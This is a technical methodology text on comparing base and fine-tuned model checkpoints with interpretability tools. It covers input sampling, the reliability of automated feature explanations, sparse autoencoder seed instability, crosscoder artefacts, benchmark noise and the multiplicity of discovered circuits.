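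Reading the last token and pooling are different measurements, so a paper should state which it used. Aligning positions can't remove the tokenizer's effect on training. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), the first layer where English and German text had highly similar representations was layer 13 with a tokenizer trained on 419 languages, and layers 12, 11 and 10 with tokenizers trained on 20, five and two languages. The shift is a real difference between the models, but someone who didn't know about the tokenizers might easily attribute it to the architecture.

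### Fixed text or the model's own text

A researcher can run both checkpoints on the same fixed text or run each one on text it generated. If each checkpoint runs on its own text, a difference in activations may only reflect that one model writes longer sentences or more code. Using the same fixed text avoids this problem, but the result may not describe the models as people use them.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) puts a limit on how far the two approaches can disagree when the measurement is a model's average loss:

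|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ 2 · L_max · TV

R_gen is the average loss on the model's own text, R_disc is the average loss on fixed text, and L_max is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of text, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The same inequality holds for the average of any bounded statistic, including the strength of a feature. It only limits how large the gap between the averages can be, so two very different sets of text may still give the same average.

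As a side check, Chen and colleagues had each checkpoint continue a set of prompts. They ran the continuations through a small separate model, Pythia-70m, and looked for a drop in how evenly the features were used. When they repeated this for one GRPO checkpoint with different amounts of sampling, the change ranged from −0.19 to +0.32 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample.

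New text can also make a feature look absent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features whose explanations scored above 0.9 but which never fired on passages that a language model wrote to activate them. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the passages opened with the relevant words.

If the question requires text the checkpoints wrote themselves, it helps to run each checkpoint on both its own text and the other's. A difference that remains when both run on the same text comes from the weights, and one that depends on which checkpoint wrote the text comes from what the models write.

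### The same features on new samples of text

Even with all of these choices fixed, sampling variation remains. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured it for automated explanations, in which one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it and another scores the description. The team used sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires from the description alone, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
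- Detection: the scorer sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the right ones.
- Purity: the score is high if the texts that activate the feature most strongly clearly show the described concept.

They then varied one part of the pipeline at a time, using four corpora, five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly, two explainer models (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and three paraphrases of each explanation.

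To summarize the results, they used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. If features differ with a variance of 0.03 and a new draw adds a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the team counts as good. Below 0.5 they call it poor. At zero, a feature's score on one draw says nothing about its score on the next. (Estimates can come out slightly negative.) Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

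| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores stayed consistent when the explainer changed, with an ICC of 0.846 on Apertus-8B. Rewording the explanation had little effect except on fuzzing scores. But when the texts were redrawn, the ICC for simulation and purity fell to about zero. Checking that the explanations still agree doesn't catch this problem. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The team suspects that the texts used for scoring caused this variation.

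The pipeline also affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder, which such scores are often used to compare. The choice among three designs accounted for 0–3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, where the paper reports 15% in one place and 11% in another. The headline comparison slightly favors the conclusion because it adds four pipeline choices together and compares them with one design choice. Still, the corpus alone accounted for more variance than the design in all eight combinations. The shares are approximate because the team did not run every combination of choices, and they used one scorer and one layer per model.

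*Top-k Jaccard lift* measures whether two runs pick out the same best features. It is the Jaccard overlap between the two runs' lists of the k highest-scoring features, divided by the overlap expected by chance, so a lift of 1 is chance level. Two random picks of k features from a pool of N would share about k²/N features, which gives a Jaccard of k / (2N − k). With a pool of 190 features and k = 10, chance is 10/370, or 0.027. Two lists that share a single feature score 1/19, or 0.053, which is a lift of 1.9, so the team's suggested pass mark of 2 is lenient at this size.

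On new draws, the lift for simulation, detection and purity was near or below 1 at k = 10 and k = 20. Detection's average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws on Pythia-160M. Averages over a couple of hundred features are stable because some scores rise while others fall, but they don't show which scores changed. Simulation's average, however, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on the same draws. Scoring two identical checkpoints on different draws could therefore produce almost entirely different lists of "most interpretable features".

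Low agreement across corpora can reflect real specialization. A feature for Python syntax should score well on GitHub code and badly on Wikipedia. The team argues that specialization can't explain all the disagreement, because the lift between the Pile and C4 was only 0.68 at k = 10, and both are general web text. But the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so some specialization is possible even between these two. Taking several samples from each corpus helps identify specialized features. If a feature's score differs more between corpora than between samples of one corpus, the feature is probably specialized.

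### General text against task prompts

It seems natural to look for the effects of function-calling training on function-calling prompts. Chen and colleagues did this with 500 of the task's own prompts in the chat template, reading the last token, where the model is about to write its call. They compared the results with those from general text:

| | General text | Task prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Jaccard between GRPO runs (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.9626 ± 0.0016 | 0.7551 ± 0.0403 |
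| Edge Jaccard between base and SFT | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| z | −15.9 | −1.06 |
| Smallest shift they would flag (two standard deviations) | 0.0032 | 0.0806 |

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the base-to-SFT value and the average for pairs of GRPO runs. Both columns use the GRPO family as the reference, so neither shows how SFT compares with its own reruns. The general-text column also mixes graphs built on different types of GPU, but rebuilding them on one type widened the gap (−19.8).

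SFT stands out clearly from the GRPO runs on general text but not on task prompts, even though its shift was larger on task prompts (0.043 below the GRPO average, against 0.025 on general text). The GRPO runs differed from one another about 25 times as much on task prompts, so the smallest detectable shift there was about three times SFT's shift on general text. Chen and colleagues suggest that SFT mainly weakened connections involving boilerplate text, which function-calling prompts barely use. The dictionary also fits the task prompts less well, capturing 81–84% of the variance in the activations against about 94% on general text. Because the two sets of inputs differ in topic, length and template, the experiment can't show which of these caused the extra noise.

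SFT serves here as a *positive control*, a case with a known effect that the instrument must detect before its failures to detect anything mean much. It failed to detect SFT on the task prompts, so we can't conclude anything about GRPO from its failure to detect GRPO on them (z = −0.23). It did detect SFT on general text, but general text may not be the right choice everywhere. Wolfram and Schein found the reverse for Gemma-2-9B, whose base and instruction-tuned versions looked alike on web text but diverged in the later layers on instruction prompts. It is safer to run a positive control on each kind of input before deciding which to rely on.

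### Drawing the inputs and pairing the models

Researchers should freeze the list of inputs before looking at any difference between the checkpoints, and publish it. The list should contain the exact token IDs each model receives and the token positions analyzed, because a corpus name and sample size don't specify the template, truncation or tokenizer. Freezing the list also stops researchers from trying corpora until one shows a difference.

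The next step is to draw several more lists in the same way and repeat the whole comparison on each, including any feature selection. Five lists are a reasonable start, since five draws revealed so much about the explanation scores. Méloux and colleagues' reruns showed that circuit discovery needs this repetition too.

Resampling whole texts rather than tokens gives more accurate error bars. The tokens in a passage share a topic and a style, so 500 passages of 64 tokens provide far fewer than 32,000 independent observations. If m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the intraclass correlation between tokens of the same text, treating tokens as independent understates the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 64 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 7.3, so the error bars are 2.7 times too narrow.

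The last step is to run both models on the same texts, take the difference in score for each text, and resample those differences. If the scores have standard deviation σ in each model and correlate at r across texts, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r). At r = 0.95, pairing gives the same precision as 20 times as many unpaired texts. Chen and colleagues used pairing when they swapped out selected features on 4,816 held-out passages and measured the change in each model's predictions. By resampling whole passages, they detected a difference between the models of −0.016 (95% interval −0.022 to −0.011), though the change in the fine-tuned model was more than 20 times as large.

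Their accuracy test shows why pairing matters. SFT raised function-calling accuracy by 0.11 on 100 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.24. All the checkpoints had answered the same 100 problems, but the team had no record of individual answers, so it had to treat the scores as independent. Saving the result for every text takes almost no effort and keeps the paired analysis possible.

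Resampling works less well for a statistic with a hard cutoff, such as the 10,000 heaviest edges. A resample of 500 texts contains only about 316 different ones because some repeat, so the graphs lose rare edges for reasons unrelated to the models. Drawing new texts for each repetition avoids this problem. With either method, both checkpoints should get the same texts in each repetition.

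## Choosing the set of features used to read each checkpoint

With the texts and token positions frozen, a researcher has a set of activations from each checkpoint and needs some way to describe them. Chen and colleagues used one feature dictionary, fitted to the base model, for every checkpoint. They could also have trained a dictionary on each checkpoint, trained one on several checkpoints together, or compared the activations directly. Each design assumes something different about what the checkpoints share:

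| Design | What it assumes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary from the base model, used on all checkpoints | The other checkpoints still use the base model's directions | It has no feature for anything new |
| A separate dictionary for each checkpoint | Training a dictionary twice gives the same features | Two dictionaries differ even for the same model |
| One dictionary trained jointly (a crosscoder) | The training penalty doesn't favour one model | A shared feature can look specific to one model |
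| No dictionary | The models' activations use the same coordinates | A difference shows up but has no name |

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Reading every checkpoint with the same dictionary removes the need to match features across dictionaries, and random variation between dictionary training runs can't create a difference between two checkpoints.

The dictionary does have to describe all of the checkpoints reasonably well. The usual check is the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

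U = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, h̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over the test inputs. U is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if the dictionary does only as well as always guessing the average. Many papers report the explained variance, 1 − U, which is negative when the dictionary does worse than the average. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, U was between 0.0588 and 0.0593 for the base, SFT and GRPO checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues could treat the reconstructions as equally good.

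Checkpoints that are further apart may fail this check, even within one training run. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested a dictionary on two checkpoints of Pythia-70m, from steps 3,000 and 143,000. The dictionary explained 0.907 of the variance in the checkpoint it came from and −0.86 in the other. In a tiny two-layer model, a dictionary still explained 0.90 to 0.95 of the variance across a gap of 28,000 steps. Each result comes from a single pair of checkpoints, so they show only that the problem can occur.

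A low U also doesn't prove that the dictionary has a feature for everything the checkpoint does. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 and, when it fires, moves the activation by half its typical distance from the average. This feature carries 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025 of the variance. If the base dictionary misses it completely, U rises by about 0.00025, which is half the spread among the three Qwen checkpoints and too little to notice. If the new feature's direction is close to an old feature's, the old feature will seem to fire more strongly, and a researcher would mislabel the change.

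To check for changes the dictionary misses, the researcher can compare the reconstruction errors, h − ĥ, of both checkpoints on the same tokens. If the errors differ in a consistent direction, something outside the dictionary has changed. The researcher should also compute U on the same kind of input as the comparison, because the same dictionary fits general text better than function-calling prompts.

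The dictionary's design keeps some statistics constant. The Qwen dictionaries use TopK, which always keeps 50 features, so someone measuring whether reinforcement learning makes a model's features sparser would find no change, whatever the training did.

Chen and colleagues dropped this statistic for TopK dictionaries and kept it for JumpReLU ones, in which each feature fires when it exceeds its own learned threshold. The number of active features barely changed on the Tulu 3 checkpoints. It rose in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whereas they would expect it to fall if post-training narrowed the set of features in use. Part of that rise may come from larger activations, which Minder and colleagues observed in the chat model relative to its base. With fixed thresholds, larger activations let more features fire.

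Dictionary width can also create a misleading trend. Bigger models often come with wider dictionaries, so a statistic that depends on width will seem to depend on model size. Chen and colleagues found an apparent scaling law in the concentration of their graphs, but it came from a denominator tied to dictionary width and disappeared when they used statistics that don't depend on width.

For example, in the base graph for Qwen3-1.7B, the top 1% of active features is about 22 features, which receive 42.7% of the weight. The top 1% of the whole dictionary of 32,768 features would be 328 features, which would receive more than 65% of the weight, since the top 10% of active features (about 223) receive 65.0%. With a dictionary twice as wide, the top 1% would be 655 features and their share would be higher still, even if the graph were identical. Counting only active features reduces this problem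 but doesn't remove it, because the number of active features can also depend on the width. Chen and colleagues list the top-1% share as not comparable across widths.

### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

A dictionary trained separately on each checkpoint can learn new features that the base dictionary lacks. But autoencoder training starts from random values and can reach many different solutions, so the dictionaries may differ for reasons unrelated to the checkpoints.

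Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on activations from one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. So if someone trains one autoencoder on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, 70% of the second autoencoder's features could look new even if fine-tuning added none.

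To get that 30%, they first had to pair up the features, because the numbering within a dictionary is arbitrary. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but then two features can claim the same partner. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For example, suppose the cosines are:

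| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A features are nearest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because this gives a total of 1.65, while the other pairing gives 1.00.

Features can always be paired, even between unrelated dictionaries, so the comparison also needs a similarity cut-off. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The choice of pairing rule seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched features (an overlap of 0.978).

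Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, a feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who found the citation feature only in a fine-tuned model could easily mistake it for legal knowledge added by fine-tuning. Training more dictionaries helps slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others.

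Small dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* used a dictionary of only 15 features to sort the sentences in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning into types. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched across five seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 mid-sized dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in a new one.

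| Model | Features in the dictionary | Share that recurs with a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |

The models, activations and matching rules differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The rule behind the GPT-2 figure, for example, counts features as matched if only their decoder directions match. But Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they varied the dictionary width on a single model. Keeping more features active lowered the overlap, and training for longer raised it. Dictionaries trained with the older L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, overlapped more than TopK ones.

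Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take a more optimistic view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. They argue that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common.

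This can be consistent with the 30% figure, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. A large dictionary can contain a stable core of common features while its rare features mostly depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Unfortunately, a feature that narrow fine-tuning adds might well be rare.

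The texts used to train the dictionaries also matter. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, only 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Two checkpoints therefore need dictionaries trained on the same texts, or the comparison will reflect the difference between the texts.

### When single features don't recur but their region does

An unstable feature, one that fails to recur in a new dictionary, may be noise, or the new dictionary may have divided the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. As a group, the unstable features of one dictionary spanned the same region as those of other dictionaries. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary also worked almost as well on another.

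The region is large, though. Its effective dimension was about 59% to 65% of the space, against 80% for the stable features, so a fair amount of overlap would occur by chance. If a feature appears in only one checkpoint's dictionary, it still seems right to check whether the other dictionary can rebuild its direction from several features before calling it new.

The unstable features also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing unstable features changed the reconstruction only slightly, even when they removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often.

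A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that two features do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on image models by removing a feature, separately removing its match from another dictionary, and comparing how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

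Li also gives a cheap approximation that compares what the two features add to the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is how closely the features' firing agrees across tokens (also a cosine), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes at 0.25 or below. If we choose the best possible r, which is cρ, the error becomes 1 − (cρ)², so passing requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair at the usual cut-off of c = 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 and fails even if the features fire on exactly the same tokens. So "30% of features are shared" can be a generous count if "shared" is supposed to mean interchangeable. (Li's experiments cover only image models, and the dictionaries had many more active features than is usual for language models.)

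Comparisons between separately trained dictionaries need a second dictionary for the same checkpoint as a control. Suppose two dictionaries for the base model share 30% of their features, and a base dictionary shares 27% with the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Then only the three-point gap could reflect fine-tuning, and it would take several seeds to tell whether that gap is real.

### Rotations between separately trained models

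Matching by cosine assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. This is reasonable for a parent and a lightly fine-tuned descendant, but separately trained models start from different random weights, so the direction for "is written in French" can differ between them. If the second model's activations are a rotated version of the first's, a feature with direction d in the first has direction Rd in the second, where R is the rotation. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between d and Rd is typically within about 0.05 of zero, so cosine matching would find no matches even though the two models have identical features.

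McCann tested whether a dictionary from one model can reconstruct another model's activations, using nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. The explained variance was negative at every layer after the first two. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's (a Procrustes fit). After rotation, the same dictionary explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

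The evidence is weaker than McCann's conclusion that the models have the same features up to a rotation. In McCann's toy model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score mostly shows that the main axes of variation line up. Even after rotation, the average correlation between a feature's firing in two copies of Pythia was only 0.25 to 0.44.

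One of McCann's results is also hard to explain. Dictionaries trained separately on the different copies had closely matching decoder directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. But if the features had rotated along with the activations, each feature would in effect be compared with about 4,000 unrelated directions, and its best cosine would be below 0.2. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random values, with decoders that moved little during training, but McCann doesn't report the seeds, so we can't tell.

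The same issue affects some public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They warn that the shared seed probably explains some of one study's success in finding matching features in adjacent layers. Anyone who compares two dictionaries should find out how each was initialised before giving much weight to their agreement.

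For separately trained models, one option is to fit a rotation on texts kept apart from the test inputs, then match features by direction. Another is to match features that fire on the same texts, which doesn't depend on coordinates. When Peng and colleagues matched features this second way, about 60% to 66% of those in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted, slightly fewer than with cosine matching.

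### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it describes both models with the same features. Its encoder takes the two models' activations for the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths, f, from which the decoder rebuilds both activations:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat

Here dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are feature j's directions in the two models, and the b terms are constants. To find features that only the chat model seems to have (chat-only features), researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

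Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 1 if only the chat direction has nonzero length, 0 if only the base direction does, and about 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues counted features with Δ above 0.9 as chat-only.

As the Gemma 2 2B example showed, some of these chat-only features are false. For each feature, the L1 penalty adds λ · f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the reconstruction error, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty creates false chat-only features in two ways.

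In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty shrinks a small but real direction to zero. Suppose a concept's direction has length a in the base model and the concept's strength is fixed at 1. The crosscoder learns the length b that minimises (a − b)² + λb, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its Δ is exactly 1, although the base model has the concept too.

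In *latent decoupling*, the base model's version of the concept ends up in other features. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of λf · (1 + 1) = 2λf. A chat-only feature plus a base-only feature, each with one direction of length 1, has the same total penalty, λf + λf, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that point in exactly the same direction.

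They detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β · f · d_chat − h_base‖²

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio β_base / β_chat, which is near 0 if the concept really is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. To find which problem is responsible, they split the base activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and calculate the ratio for each. A high *error ratio* means the concept is in the reconstruction error, which points to shrinkage. A high *reconstruction ratio* means other features already reconstruct the concept, which points to decoupling.

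Minder and colleagues ran this check on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B over 50 million tokens. The L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of features that both models share. The study counted a feature as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5, and most of the chat-only features did not meet both thresholds.

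Their alternative, BatchTopK, doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push small directions to shrink to nothing. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest features across the batch and sets the others to zero. This limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because both would count toward it. With both crosscoders set to 100 active features on average, the BatchTopK version's chat-only features had error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios that didn't overlap with those of the shared features. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

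They also checked whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of chosen features, ran the rest of the chat model, and measured how much of the gap to the real chat model's predictions this closed. With BatchTopK, the high-Δ half of the features closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half. But when they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat features, but Δ was a bad way to find them.

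The same experiment measures how much a dictionary can miss. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full replies with either crosscoder. Adding only the chat model's reconstruction errors closed slightly more than that. Even a dictionary trained on both models left out at least as much of the behavioural difference as it captured, at least over long replies. (Over the first nine tokens, the features did much better than the errors.)

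Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places, because the two models share one activation strength for each feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Crosscoders also start from random values, like other autoencoders, so it would be sensible to train several and keep only the chat-only features that recur, especially since Paulo and Belrose found TopK dictionaries more sensitive to the seed than L1 ones.

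### Random directions, or no dictionary

Chen and colleagues tested whether their findings depended on a trained dictionary by replacing the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, keeping about 50 active per activation as before, and rebuilding the graphs. The random graphs were less stable, with an average edge Jaccard of 0.880 between two GRPO runs, down from 0.963. But the SFT checkpoint stood out just as clearly from that reference, by 16.4 standard deviations with random directions and 15.9 with the trained encoder, and the GRPO checkpoint still didn't stand out.

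This makes sense because a random direction still responds when activations move. The result suggests that the trained dictionary is needed only to identify which features changed, not to detect the change from SFT. But the control used a single random draw and compared SFT with reruns of GRPO instead of reruns of SFT. A few more draws would show how much the result varies, without any more training.

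Li's test showed that random directions do much worse when the claim is about individual features. But a plausible description doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced features with convincing explanations.

If a random dictionary can detect the change, a dictionary may not be needed at all. The simplest alternative is to subtract the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same tokens. In the study of narrow fine-tuning described earlier, this difference alone revealed the training topic. The method needs no fitting, so it has no seed or width. But it assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, so it is a poor choice for separately trained models. It can also miss a change that pushes activations one way on some texts and the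 opposite way on others.

For separately trained models, Wolfram and Schein's approach of finding which texts have the most similar activations works better. A rotation doesn't change the distance between two activations, so it can't change which texts are neighbours. However, it is hard to tell from a difference in neighbours which concept changed.

### Noise in dictionary benchmarks

Researchers often pick the dictionary with the best benchmark scores, or score the same dictionary on two checkpoints and interpret the difference as a change in the model. Both uses need an estimate of the noise in the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this noise for SAEBench, the standard suite, by running each test five times on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a different seed each time.

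If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two single scores need to differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The factor is 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, times √2 because both scores are noisy.) Some results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | Whether a few features can classify texts, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
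| Automated interpretation | Whether descriptions predict when features fire | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | Like sae-probes, but over 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | Whether removing features removes a planted bias | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing features affects only the intended concept | 0.094 | 0.083 |

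So if a feature classifies texts with 0.72 accuracy in the base model and 0.75 in the fine-tuned one, the difference is within the noise. For the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. These figures only cover the noise from rerunning a test on one dictionary with the same model and tokens. Redrawing the texts for automated explanations can add much more noise, as the earlier work on explanation scores showed.

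Retraining the dictionary adds its own noise. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other 27, the best variant changed with each seed. At 500 features, scores on two benchmarks, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends not using these two benchmarks.

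It is safer to choose the dictionary before looking at any difference between the models, based on how well it reconstructs each checkpoint's activations and how it scores on a low-noise test such as sae-probes. If the difference between two dictionaries' scores is within the noise, running the comparison with both will show whether the finding depends on which dictionary is used.

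## Building graphs and circuits with the same settings

A feature dictionary describes the activations at one place in a model. Researchers build graphs to describe how one part of the model affects another. Chen and colleagues linked features that tend to be strong on the same texts, which requires no intervention on the model. Circuit discovery changes what one component passes to another and measures the effect on the output. It has many more settings, and reasonable choices can produce very different circuits from the same model.

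### How researchers find a circuit

The standard practice task is *indirect object identification*. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The graph's nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 small has 156 such components and 32,491 edges, counting each head's three inputs (query, key and value) separately.

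To score an edge, the researcher needs the prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′ that lacks the information the task depends on, for example because the names are different. They run the model on x, but send the activation from x′ along edge e. The score is the change in the output:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

Y could be how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If the swap lowers this preference from 3.0 to 2.2, the edge scores −0.8. The researcher averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages as the circuit. To test the circuit, they replace the activations on all the other edges and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which is the circuit's *faithfulness*.

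Exact scoring takes two model runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the scores by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between x′ and x. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, instead of averaging and ranking scores.

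The researcher has to choose at least seven things along the way. The last column gives the number of options that Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took from published software:

| Setting | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which quantity the edge scores refer to | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces an activation, such as zero or an average | 7 |
| Corrupted input | How x′ differs from x | 4 |
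| Metric | How to judge whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour | 4 |
| Size rule | How good a circuit must be, and so how many edges it keeps | 3 |
| Prompt wording | Which template the prompts follow | 2 |
| Seed | Which prompts the researcher samples | 5 |

### One model, thousands of circuits

Mahale ran every combination of these settings on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Two of the ablation options don't use the corrupted input, so the grid has 18,480 combinations. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit satisfied the size rule for 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a circuit.

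The median pair of circuits had an edge Jaccard of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. To see whether these differences would change a conclusion, Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file to explain its system under the EU's AI Act. The statement gives whether early, middle or late layers dominate the circuit and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed. The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement described a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), followed by a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers (28.5%).

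The model was the same every time. So if one paper finds a circuit in a base model, and another uses different settings on the fine-tuned version, the two circuits could easily look unrelated even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Agreeing on one setting still leaves most pairs of circuits with different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same metric, which was the setting that most influenced the statements, 59.4% of pairs still differed. With the same ablation method, 70.1% differed, and with the same seed, 73.1% did. The metric had little effect on circuit size. It explained 0.7% of the variance in size (on a log scale), while the combination of ablation method and corrupted input explained 78.8%. A lab that standardized only the settings with the most effect on size would therefore have missed the metric. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and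 also removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on where in the model the behaviour happens.

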